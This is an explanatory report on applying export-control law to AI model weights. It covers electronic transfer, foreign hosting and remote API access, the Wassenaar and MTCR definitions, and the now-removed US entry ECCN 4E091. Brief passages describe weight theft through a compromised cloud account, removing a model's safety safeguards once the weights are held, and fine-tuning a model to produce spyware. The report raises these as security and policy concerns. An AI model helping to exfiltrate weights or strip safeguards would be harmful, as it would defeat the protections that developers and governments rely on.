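# Moving AI model weights across borders: electronic transfer, foreign hosting and remote access

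## How model weights can cross a border, and how a model can be used without crossing one

Export controls are laws that require a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Trained AI models fit these laws awkwardly. The valuable part of a model is its weights, a very large file of numbers that anyone who holds it can send to another continent in minutes. The owner can also keep the file at home and let people around the world use the model over the internet. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of microelectronics at the border, but they have no similar opportunity to inspect a file or an online service, according to *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

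Governments and lawyers also disagree about which of these acts is an export, and much of the argument depends on what physically moves, and where. The disagreement began to matter in practice in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first time anyone had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

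### From the training cluster to an answer

A language model converts a user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and then chooses the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly to improve the output, and they stay fixed when training ends. The architecture is the order and layout of the operations, a parameter is any learned number, and inference is the running of a finished model. A person who has the weights, the architecture and enough computing power can run the model without the training data or help from its developers.

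*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, gives a detailed design for moving weights from the developer to the point of use. The design is for a high-security service, so an ordinary one may skip some of the safeguards, but the weights take much the same route.

Training normally leaves the weights in readable form, in storage that belongs to the developer. The developer then encrypts them. Without the key the encrypted file is noise, so it can sit in ordinary cloud storage, and the developer can copy it to each region where it wants to serve customers. (A region, in the cloud companies' usage, is a group of data centres in one area, such as London or Oregon.)

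Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed that inference needs, so the machine serving a large model needs the key to decrypt its weights. A separate key service holds that key. In their design, the machine first sets up a sealed area of memory that its own operating system cannot read. The sealed area sends the key service a signed statement of exactly which code is running inside it, together with a fresh public key. The key service checks the statement, encrypts the decryption key with the public key, and sends it back in a form that only the sealed area can decrypt. The program inside then decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the multiplying.

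In remote serving, a customer's software sends a request through an API, the interface to a served model. The accelerators run the calculation and an answer goes back to the customer. The weights stay in the accelerators' memory for the next request.

Where the key service runs matters a good deal for the law. It can run on the same cloud as the model, inside the sealed area, or on the developer's own machine elsewhere. So the file can be in one country and the key in another, and either can cross a border without the other.

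### How big the file is, and how small an answer is

*Ling-2.6-1T*, whose weights anyone can download, has a trillion parameters. If each is stored in one byte, the file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. It would also fit on an ordinary portable drive.

A model's answers are far smaller than its weights. Models read and write in tokens, which are word fragments of about four characters in English, so an answer of 1,000 tokens is roughly 4 kilobytes. At that size, 250 million answers would equal the size of the weights.

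The largest open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) are somewhat bigger. *Kimi K3*, a model card from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, with weights stored in a four-bit format. At exactly four bits per weight, the file would be 1.4 terabytes and would take about 19 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. The real file will be somewhat larger, because the format also stores scaling factors. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but the subset changes from one token to the next, so the server needs the full file and has to keep all the parameters ready.

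Some security engineers want to use the difference in size between weights and answers as a defence. "Egress limiting" caps how much data can leave a data centre, so a thief cannot take more than the cap allows, however clever the break-in. A cap of 10 gigabytes would let out only one per cent of the trillion-parameter file, but it would also let out only 2.5 million uncompressed answers, which a busy service would soon use up. A tight limit therefore hurts paying customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) develops this idea by compressing the answers. Text shrinks a great deal and weights generally do not, so the limit can be tighter than the raw volume of answers would allow.

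These comparisons measure the volume of data, not what a recipient can learn from it. Four kilobytes can hold a working description of a software flaw, which could be worth far more than a terabyte of casual conversation. The egress paper proposes one arrangement in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the user. This would be pointless if the value of a model's output depended only on its size.

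### Five situations

The same model can reach foreigners in five ways that export-control law may treat differently.

| Situation | What crosses the border | Who can read the weights as a result |
|---|---|---|
| A copy sent abroad | The whole file, readable or with its key | The recipient |
| An encrypted copy stored abroad | The encrypted file, without the key | Nobody new |
| A copy run abroad by its owner | The file, and the key when the model starts | The owner's foreign servers, and perhaps their operator |
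| A foreign national opening the weights at home | Nothing | That person |
| A user abroad receiving only answers | A request one way, an answer the other | Nobody new |

Kimi K3 is an example of a model whose owner willingly lets copies go abroad. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants rights free of charge to anyone who obtains a copy, including the weights and code. According to NVIDIA (2026), the model appeared on the download site Hugging Face on 16 July 2026, and the American chipmaker's own hosted version followed on 20 August. Requests to that version need not pass through Moonshot.

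Holding an encrypted copy of a model's weights is different from holding a readable one. In the set-up that NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes, the developer ships encrypted weights to another company's hardware, and a key service releases the key only after checking the machine and its software. The host can run the service but cannot read the model. Until the key is released, the host has only a terabyte of unreadable data. After that, readable weights exist abroad, though inside a sealed area, and the case should be treated as a copy running abroad.

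Developers already routinely run copies of their models abroad. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* offers eligible business customers inference on chips in Europe, the United States or the United Arab Emirates, though only one model, GPT-5.2, is available in the Emirates. Inference needs readable weights in the chips' memory, so each offer implies a copy of the weights in that place. OpenAI will store customers' chats in ten regions, including India and Japan, but it promises local inference in only three, and storing chats in a region does not imply that the weights are there.

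AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists the regions where customers can use each model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several developers, but a listed region does not necessarily hold a copy of the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 can process requests entirely within London or Melbourne, so a copy must run in both. The United Arab Emirates is listed only for "global" routing, under which Amazon may send a request to any supported commercial region in the world. A customer there can use the model whether or not a copy is in the country.

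The company that owns a model may not hold every copy of it. On Bedrock, Amazon places each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Amazon therefore holds the copy of Claude in London, although Anthropic owns the model.

A foreign national can gain access to model weights without the weights leaving the country. For example, an engineer from abroad at a laboratory in California might log in to the company's storage and load the file. The weights stay in California, but a citizen of another country has now seen them or could copy them, and may later return home.

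The remaining case, by far the most common, is a user abroad who receives only the model's answers. Here, as Rozenshtein puts it, the weights never leave the provider's servers. Whether the answer crosses a border depends on where the provider runs the model. Under the default setting in Anthropic's *Data residency*, inference may run in any available geography, and the response reports which one was used. Customers can restrict inference to US servers for 1.1 times the standard price on recent models. If a Londoner's request runs in London, the answer crosses no border, because the weights were sent there beforehand. If the same request runs in Virginia, the answer crosses the Atlantic and the weights stay where they are.

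### The basic words of export control

Most of the vocabulary comes from the American rules, and other countries use similar terms. These rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. People often call items covered by the EAR "dual-use", meaning they have both commercial and military applications. The term is informal, and the EAR also cover purely commercial items, according to a glossary from the University of Arkansas at Little Rock.

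A control list names the items that a government regulates most closely. The American list has ten categories, including computers and telecommunications, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*. Each category has five groups, lettered A to E, and the last two are software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An entry number beginning 4E refers to technology in the computer category. Whether the sale of a listed item needs a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular transaction, depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

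The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an export to include any actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, "in any manner". This covers uploads as well as physical shipments, with exceptions, including one for certain encrypted files. A file sent to India through Ireland is an export to India. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the end user or end use of an item within one foreign country.

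Suppose an American developer's weights are on the control list. Copying them from Virginia to London is an export. Copying the London file to Melbourne is a reexport, even though the file doesn't pass through the United States. If the developer's London office gives its copy to a British bank, that is an in-country transfer, even if the file never leaves the building.

The definition of export also covers the engineer in California. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. None of these definitions mentions a user who sends a model a question and gets an answer.

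The exporter is the party with the authority to decide on and control the sending. That party is usually easy to identify for a physical shipment, but may be harder to identify for weights on rented servers, because the developer chooses the regions and a cloud company's machines do the copying.

### Recalling a copy and cutting off access

Sending a file leaves the original in place, and the sender cannot take the copy back. The recipient has everything needed to run the model, alter it and pass it on. A developer can ask the recipient to delete the file, and a court can order it, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. If Moonshot took Kimi K3 off Hugging Face, it would stop new downloads from that page but would not affect the copies people already have.

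With remote serving, by contrast, the provider's machines compute every answer, so the provider can refuse further requests from one customer, a whole country or everybody. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide within hours of the government's letter.

An encrypted copy abroad falls between the two. The owner cannot get the file back but can decline to release the key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when the weights need decrypting. Withholding the key works only if the readable weights never leave the sealed area and nobody else gains control of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over the administrator's account at the developer's cloud provider, finds the encrypted file, and decrypts it after a small change to the access policy. The owner is then in the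 same position as someone who has sent out a readable copy.

Cutting off access stops only future requests. A customer who asked the model for a program last week and saved it still has the program.

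## Wassenaar and missile-regime rules on transfers without a physical object

Most industrial countries control much the same items as the United States because their governments negotiate common lists. Two of the groups that negotiate these lists have rules that bear on AI models. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles, large drones, and the parts and know-how for making them. Both groups had to decide how to treat exports without a physical object long before model weights became a concern.

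### How the two groups work

Forty-two states take part in Wassenaar, including the United States, India, Japan, Russia and nearly all of the European Union, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). China is not a member. Members normally meet once a year in Vienna and decide by consensus, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, so any one of them can block a change.

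Wassenaar members agree on control lists and on advice about applying them, but no treaty obliges them to follow either. National governments issue the export licences. A company in Lyon, for example, applies to the French government, which decides under French and EU law.

*Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the common standards as a minimum to which members can add their own controls. At least 22 states outside the membership, including Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, use either Wassenaar's dual-use list or the EU's, which incorporates it.

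The MTCR is smaller, with 35 member countries according to *Ringing the changes*, an article in the trade journal WorldECR. It also works by consensus and leaves licensing to its members. It focuses on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, but its list, the Annex, also includes many components and some smaller systems.

### What counts as technology and software

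Both lists start from physical things. Software and technology mostly get onto them through a connection with a listed machine or material.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines technology, much as the American rules do, as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. This information can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, tables and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. "Use" means operating, installing, maintaining or repairing the product.

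The definition of "technology" would cover almost any instruction manual, so a General Technology Note narrows it. Governments control technology only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning it is the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that put the item on the list. If a laser is listed because of its power, the design of the part that produces the power qualifies, but a drawing of the carrying case doesn't. Information that qualifies stays controlled even when someone uses it for an unlisted product. The note exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

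Software is a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, or that someone can convert into that form. A General Software Note exempts three kinds:

- retail software that buyers can install without much help
- software in the public domain
- the minimum code needed to install, run or repair an item whose export a government has already approved

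The members did not apply the first and last of these exemptions to encryption software, which shows that they can withhold an exemption from an item they think is sensitive enough.

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines software in the same way and technology in nearly the same way, again dividing technology into technical data and technical assistance, but it adds algorithms to the examples of technical data. Its technology note applies to technology "directly associated" with a listed item, but only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". A member whose law does not cover spoken advice, for example, can therefore leave it uncontrolled.

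Under the MTCR's rules, approval to export an item also allows the exporter to send software that fixes bugs, provided the software does not otherwise improve the item. If weights count as software, a company with approval to export a drone could send corrected weights to fix a fault in the onboard model, but it would need new approval to send retrained weights that made the drone fly better.

### Sending it without a disk

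Bromley and Maletta (2018), in *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, trace these rules to COCOM, the Cold War body through which Western states restricted exports to the Eastern Bloc. In the 1970s its members agreed to control technology "insofar as national legislation allowed", and in the early 1990s they adopted the narrower "required" test. Wassenaar inherited both the test and the deference to national law. In 2001 its members agreed that their laws should permit controls on listed software and technology however the transfer takes place, so an upload should need a licence if posting a disk would. Under another of their statements, governments are expected to control intangible technology only as far as their legislation allows.

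The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) gives more practical advice. The members support national laws that define what an intangible export is, when it occurs and which ones need a licence. They also support identifying the companies, universities and individuals that hold controlled technology, and helping them set up compliance programmes. Holders should keep records of what they transferred under licence, when, and to whom. Governments should check compliance regularly, train investigators, monitor suspects and punish violations.

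The members have barely changed this text since. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) reprints it with no amendments marked. It also contains separate advice on enforcement, which the members amended in 2016. That advice now includes making sure that anyone who stores or sends controlled data digitally protects it adequately, including with encryption. In December 2025 the members updated their guidelines on company compliance programmes, but the chair's statement mentions no change to the 2006 document. The general notes look equally stable. The EU's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records no amendments to them in an update based on Wassenaar's December 2024 list and the MTCR's March 2024 Annex.

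The 2006 text advises each government to define an intangible export but offers no definition. This is its weakness when applied to AI, because two members can follow the advice and still disagree about whether a developer that copies encrypted weights to a server in London has exported anything.

### Whether weights are software, technology or neither

On a literal reading, weights aren't software, because they contain no instructions for a computer. The program that runs the model does contain instructions, but the same program may run many different models.

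A licensing official could instead reasonably treat the program and the weights as one piece of software, particularly if the developer ships them together. The program is useless without the weights, and replacing the weights changes what the computer does, much as installing a new program would.

Weights fit the technology category better because they are information, and both regimes include tables among their examples of technical data. Both also include "models", but the word appears between diagrams and formulae and almost certainly refers to engineering models. The MTCR has listed a body of data as technology in its stealth entry, which includes databases specially designed for analysing how to make a vehicle harder to detect. The United States also classified certain weights as technology when it listed them under ECCN 4E091 in January 2025, an entry it removed in November 2026.

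But technology is controlled only if it is for a listed item, so the argument for controlling a general-purpose model fails. A chatbot's weights are necessary for operating the chatbot, and the chatbot is not a listed item. In the 2022 Wassenaar list, the closest entry in the computer category is for "neural computers". The accompanying note mentions weights, but it describes a type of machine whose hardware adjusts the weights of connections between components. In December 2025, the Wassenaar chair named list changes that included lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, but no AI models. The MTCR's computer item covers machines designed or modified for missiles and built to withstand harsh conditions, and it contains no software.

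Neither Wassenaar nor the missile regime appears to have an entry that covers a general-purpose model, whether its weights count as software or technology. If Wassenaar's members agreed on one, the existing exemption for software and technology in the public domain would probably still exempt many open-weight models, depending on their licences. Software or technology is in the public domain if its owner has made it available without restrictions on passing it on, and copyright does not count as a restriction. The members could withhold the exemption for weights, but that would come too late for models already published.

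### Models built for a listed purpose

Existing entries can cover a specialised model much more easily. The table lists some of these entries, each with a hypothetical model that might fall under it.

| Entry | What it covers | A model it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar 4.D.4 | Software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", such as spyware | A model fine-tuned to produce spyware and install it on phones |
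| Wassenaar ML21 (munitions list) | Includes software specifically designed to model, simulate or evaluate military weapon systems or operational scenarios | A model trained to play out air battles for a defence ministry |
| MTCR 16.D.1 | Software specially designed for modelling, simulation or design integration of large rockets and drones | A network trained only to predict the airflow around a ballistic missile |
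| MTCR 19.D.1 | Software that coordinates several subsystems, specially designed or modified for use in rockets or drones with a range of 300 km or more | A general model adapted to handle navigation and flight control in such a drone |

A lot depends on whether an entry uses the term "specially designed" or "modified". Under the MTCR's definition, equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. A general-purpose model has many other uses, so it stays outside 16.D.1 even if it is very good at missile aerodynamics. "Modified" is looser and covers software that someone has intentionally changed to make it fit for a specified purpose, even if it remains fit for others. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task, matches that description well. A developer could therefore turn an unlisted model into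 a listed one with fairly little extra training, as in the drone example.

The MTCR's loosest term is "usable in", which means suitable for a purpose, whether or not the item was adapted for it. An entry for software "usable in" missile design would cover most capable language models and much ordinary engineering software, so governments have a strong reason not to write one.

Whether a specialised model's weights count as software or technology sometimes matters less than it seems, because Wassenaar's entry 4.E.1 covers technology for the use of listed software. If an official decides that the program running the spyware model is listed software, the weights are information necessary for operating it and are surely "peculiarly responsible" for what it can do. The developer's lawyer would reply that the program wasn't specially designed for spyware, since it can run unrelated models just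 as well, and that the weights are specialised but aren't a program. The published definitions don't settle this, so a national authority would have to.

Whether a government classes model weights as technology or software matters a good deal for defensive work. Wassenaar's members exempted vulnerability disclosure, the reporting of security flaws so they can be fixed, from the technology entry. The software entry instead exempts certain authorised updates. A security company that sends a flaw-finding model to a colleague abroad might therefore be better off if its government treats the weights as technology.

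Weights could also contain controlled technology. If an engine maker trained a model on its confidential designs, and the model could reproduce the features that put the engine on the control list, sending the weights abroad would be hard to distinguish from sending the designs.

Governments can also use catch-all controls to require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will use it or for what purpose. Wassenaar's version, as Bromley and Maletta describe it, applies to dual-use items for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. The MTCR's version applies to any destination if the item may be intended for use with delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. Britain went further in 2022, when, according to Bromley and Brockmann, it widened its military end-use control to include police and intelligence services in embargoed destinations and added China to those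 destinations. A British developer planning to send weights to a Chinese security service could therefore need a licence, even though no control list mentions weights.

However, a catch-all depends on somebody noticing the planned export in time. The EU has had a catch-all for unlisted surveillance tools since its 2021 regulation. Bromley and Brockmann know of no report of a government invoking it or a company notifying authorities under it.

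### Enforcement without a border

An electronic transfer escapes customs inspection and may leave no clear physical trace, which makes it harder to stop or to prove afterwards. Bromley and Maletta conclude that enforcement relies heavily on companies and researchers knowing the rules and policing themselves.

Their case studies show how little a licensing office may see. The cases are histories of weapons programmes rather than prosecutions, but each involves knowledge that crossed a border. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for the uranium enrichment company URENCO. He stole the blueprints of two centrifuges, then returned to Pakistan and used them to start the country's centrifuge programme. Thieves don't apply for licences, so the company had the best chance of detecting him. Other governments uncovered his later trafficking network only in 2004.

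Rihab Rashida Taha, who later led Iraq's biological weapons programme, studied plant diseases as a doctoral student at the University of East Anglia. It is still unclear whether the Iraqi government sent her there to learn what it needed or simply made use of her afterwards. She was doing an ordinary PhD, so even an attentive official would have had little to detect.

A transfer of documents can leave out much of what the recipient needs to build a weapon. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first US bomb, but Soviet scientists lacked the practical experience behind it and still needed four years to explode their own. A US official said of the weapon designs that China gave Pakistan that "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Bromley and Maletta find that, across several kinds of weapon,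 stolen data does limited harm without skilled help and, often, controlled equipment.

The need for practical skill offers much less protection when model weights are transferred, because weights are closer to a finished product than to instructions for making one. The recipient can skip the developer's years of trial and error but still needs many specialised chips, which are physical goods that governments can control at a border. Using the model to build a weapon may also take practical skill, which would preserve some of the protection.

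In other respects, weights are easier to guard than blueprints. The file is so large that a company monitoring its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing the transfer, whereas a drawing fits in an email. Also, so few companies hold the weights of the most capable closed models that a government could audit every such company under its jurisdiction, which it could never do with all the engineering firms that own controlled drawings.

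The records that Wassenaar's members recommend keeping cover only licensed transfers, so auditing them would not reveal an illegal copy. To find one, an inspector would need the company's own access logs and network data, and staff who can interpret them.

Bromley and Brockmann report that states also differ in how they interpret list entries, how much evidence they require before refusing a licence, and how willing they are to refuse one at all. They disagree in particular about cloud servers and software that customers use without downloading. The usual remedy is more guidance, which an EU expert group on intangible transfers is working on. This may help officials who are unsure what a rule means, but it won't change the practice of a government that understands the rule and prefers a lenient reading.

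### Russia's veto and the controls outside Wassenaar

Wassenaar's consensus rule has become a serious obstacle to updating its control list since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that Russia has used its veto to block updates. But at the December 2025 meeting the members still revised several entries and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary from SIPRI's yearbook, describes incremental updates across the regimes in 2025 and a Russian veto on several additions to Wassenaar's list.

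Governments that wanted those additions have increasingly made them without Russia. According to Hogan Lovells, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden have national lists that cover certain emerging technologies. *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (EMSNow, 2025) reported that the EU then added similar controls to its common list from 15 November 2025, and that Britain scheduled similar entries for 16 December.

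This avoids the veto, but national lists may differ in their wording, so an exporter can need a licence in one country and not in its neighbour. The EU's common list and the closely matching British entries reduce that problem in Europe. These states also still draw on Wassenaar's work, since SIPRI notes that they are adopting controls on items that members had already proposed and discussed there.

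The additions so far have mostly concerned the hardware behind AI. In September 2026 the European Commission added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the EU list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update also adopted Wassenaar's 2025 decisions, about nine months after the Vienna meeting. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page notes that changes can take effect on different dates in different member countries. A nine-month delay is tolerable for a laser, but it could cover most of the useful life of an AI model that its developer may replace within the year.

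Wassenaar's members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026. Listing model weights would require a government to propose it and Russia to consent, and the United States had removed its own entry for them the month before.

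## The US rule that put model weights on a control list

For about 22 months, the US control list had an entry for AI model weights, which the Wassenaar list lacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the entry, ECCN 4E091, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a long rule that was mostly about AI chips. BIS never enforced it. The text is still worth reading closely because BIS had to settle questions that any later control on weights will raise, such as how to measure a model and what to do about models that are already public.

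### Why BIS chose the weights

BIS thought a model's other parts, such as its architecture and supporting code, were poor targets for export controls. Developers often publish them, and competitors can reverse-engineer much of what stays secret. Weights are far harder to reproduce because training a leading model takes several months and thousands of advanced chips, which BIS already controlled.

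BIS also worried that someone with the weights could remove a model's safeguards more easily than an ordinary customer could. Developers build in these safeguards so that a chatbot refuses to help with, say, a chemical weapon. A single leak could also do lasting damage. In BIS's example, a terrorist organisation that obtains the weights once might then have the model's full abilities permanently.

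### Which models the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the parameters of a model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The count included arithmetic from the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not from data collection. BIS used this count as a proxy for capability because more training computation generally produces a better model with the same architecture. It promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

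BIS showed how to count training operations using a simple, fully connected network with N parameters. Each piece of training data takes 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to work out how to adjust the weights, so training on D pieces takes 6 × N × D operations. A trillion-parameter model of this kind would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion pieces of data, or tokens. A closed model built like Kimi K3, which is larger but uses only 104 billion parameters per token, would need roughly 160 trillion. File size is therefore a poor guide to whether the entry applied.

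Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one, so counting only the small model's own training would leave out computation that contributed to its abilities. BIS addressed this in a technical note. If more than 10 per cent of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. Suppose a company spends 10²⁵ operations training a small model, a third of them on unpublished text from its flagship model, which has unpublished weights and took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model's own training is a tenth of the threshold, but including the flagship's training brings the total to more than twice the threshold.

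BIS left published weights out of the entry. It judged that open models did more good than harm for now, and it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open model, since people have little reason to steal a model when they can download a better one for free.

An official would identify the most advanced published model, as judged by a range of common benchmarks, and estimate how many operations it takes to train an equally capable model by the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that counted as behind the published model and needed no licence under the entry. Developers could rely on official guidance for the figure or ask BIS to classify their model.

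Once open models passed 10²⁶ operations, each major open release would have raised the threshold, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened American export controls by publishing a model trained with enough computing power. The test also compared models by training computation rather than ability. BIS noted that closed developers have secret methods that get more out of the same computing power, so a closed model could have been better than every open one and still remained uncontrolled.

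### A model built on open weights

Many companies take an open model and train it further, so BIS had to decide when the result stops counting as open. Under Note 1 to the entry, the new weights needed no licence unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the training operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the text of the entry is what binds.)

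The entry has two notes numbered 2, so it is unclear what the 25 per cent refers to. It might be the new model's own total training, since one note defines operations in general, or the figure for the best open model, since the other note contains the comparison with that model.

Suppose officials put the best open model's training at 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A company trains it for another 6 × 10²⁵ operations and keeps the result closed. The total is 2.6 × 10²⁶, well over the entry's threshold, and the extra training is more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. If the limit is a quarter of the new model's total (6.5 × 10²⁵), the company is under it. If the limit is a quarter of the open model's figure (5 × 10²⁵), the company is over it and the entry covers the new weights.

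BIS probably meant the open model's figure, because the fixed number would never matter if the limit were a quarter of the total. Any model that reaches the entry's threshold used at least 10²⁶ operations in total, a quarter of which is 2.5 × 10²⁵.

### Which exports needed a licence

BIS required a licence for every export, reexport or in-country transfer of covered weights worldwide. It exempted most transactions with close allies through a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, a standing permission that exporters can use without applying. The exception was based on a list of 18 foreign destinations, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten EU members.

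Where the recipient had its headquarters mattered more than where the servers were. A company based in the United States or a listed destination could receive weights almost anywhere, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. If the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters anywhere else, the exporter had to apply for a licence, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

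| An American developer sends covered weights to | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Its own data centre in London | Exception available, if the site is secure |
| Its own data centre in India | Exception available, if the site is secure |
| An Indian company's servers in India | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| An Indian company's servers in London | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
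| Its own data centre in Shanghai | Licence needed, with no exception available |

BIS left 17 EU members off the list, including Poland, so a bank in Warsaw would have faced the same presumption as the Indian company.

The security conditions were to apply from 15 January 2026. A site had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet its staff, and have no windows in its server rooms. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface, much as advocates of egress limiting propose. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the site could offer access through that interface only by a narrow, carefully reviewed API. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months requires about half a megabit per second, a rate that most busy commercial services would exceed.

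BIS also waived the licence requirement for "permanent regular employees" of companies with headquarters in the United States or a listed destination. Under the deemed-export rule, a laboratory in California might otherwise have needed a licence before an Indian engineer on its staff could open the weights. A visiting researcher who did not count as permanent staff could still have needed one.

### Weights trained abroad or for a foreign-owned customer

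BIS claimed authority over some weights that had never been in the United States. It extended its existing rules on certain foreign goods made with American technology to cover models, treating a data centre as a kind of factory. If the centre's advanced chips or servers were under US jurisdiction, so were any weights trained there that met the terms of 4E091. Later fine-tuning the model on other chips, or compressing the weights, did not remove them from that jurisdiction.

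If a French developer had trained a large closed model in Marseille on Nvidia's advanced chips, copying the weights to its own data centre in Brazil would have been a reexport under US law, though the exception could have covered it. Giving them to a Brazilian company would have required a licence from BIS, which would normally have refused it. This would have been hard to enforce, because the transfer need not have involved an American company and BIS might never have heard of it.

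The American subsidiary of a foreign company could similarly rent chips from a cloud provider in Ohio and train a model on them. When the provider handed over the weights after training, it would not be an ordinary export, because the subsidiary is also in the United States. The subsidiary could then send the weights to its parent in minutes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a warning to cloud providers, known as red flag 28. It applied to a provider that helped train a covered model for a customer headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, outside the United States and the listed destinations. BIS said such work created a substantial risk of an unlicensed export, and that the provider might then have aided and abetted a violation. It said the provider should ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a licence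 or tell the customer to get one. A dishonest customer could say no, so the warning would have worked best on customers who did not know the rules.

### Why it mattered that weights were "technology"

BIS classified model weights as technology, the group marked by the E in 4E091, rather than as software. This choice had legal consequences, but BIS gave no reason for it, and elsewhere in the same document it described AI models as "software programs".

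One consequence of listing weights as technology rather than software concerns foreign employees. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not other software, and weights are hardly source code. If BIS had listed them as software, a foreign engineer could arguably have opened them in California without an export taking place, and BIS would have had little need to waive the licence for permanent employees.

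Technology controls, such as 4E001, the general technology entry in the same category, usually apply only to information for a listed item. BIS also had to avoid this limit, so in 4E091 it named the weights themselves. An official therefore did not have to show that the weights were "required" for anything else. A Wassenaar entry for weights could do the same.

### What the rule left open about remote serving

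BIS wanted foreigners to keep using American models over the internet. It said that controls on the physical location of weights and chips would leave people worldwide free to use the models through applications and APIs, on which the rule placed "no new restrictions". Its conditions for approved foreign data centres also allowed them to offer API access and rent out chips for inference. BIS would prohibit this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

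But BIS did not state, in the entry or in the general definition of an export, that serving a model's answers is not an export. A lawyer could reasonably have inferred this, because BIS designed the whole scheme on the assumption that foreign customers would carry on without licences. The inference is based on an explanatory passage and on conditions for certain data centres. The phrase "no new restrictions" does not settle what the older rules already restricted, and that question became urgent in June 2026.

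### Arguments for and against the entry

The main argument for licensing weights is that nobody can recall a copy. Officials can check the recipient and insist on a secure site if they review a transfer beforehand, but they can do very little if they learn of it afterwards. The entry would also have imposed a fairly light burden, because it covered only the largest closed models and did not restrict the API access through which most foreign customers use them.

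Critics of 4E091 can first point out that it did nothing about copies of open models. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. BIS defended the entry on the grounds that the best closed models were more powerful than open ones, so its usefulness depended on how much more powerful they were.

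Licensing also does little to prevent theft, because a spy who copies weights from a US server would ignore the licence requirement. The exception's security conditions applied only to copies that developers sent abroad, so developers could store the same weights less securely in the United States.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should have free-speech protections anyway. The exemption for published weights would have met part of this concern, since a developer could always release a model to everyone, but it would not have helped a researcher who wanted to share closed weights with a few colleagues in Warsaw.

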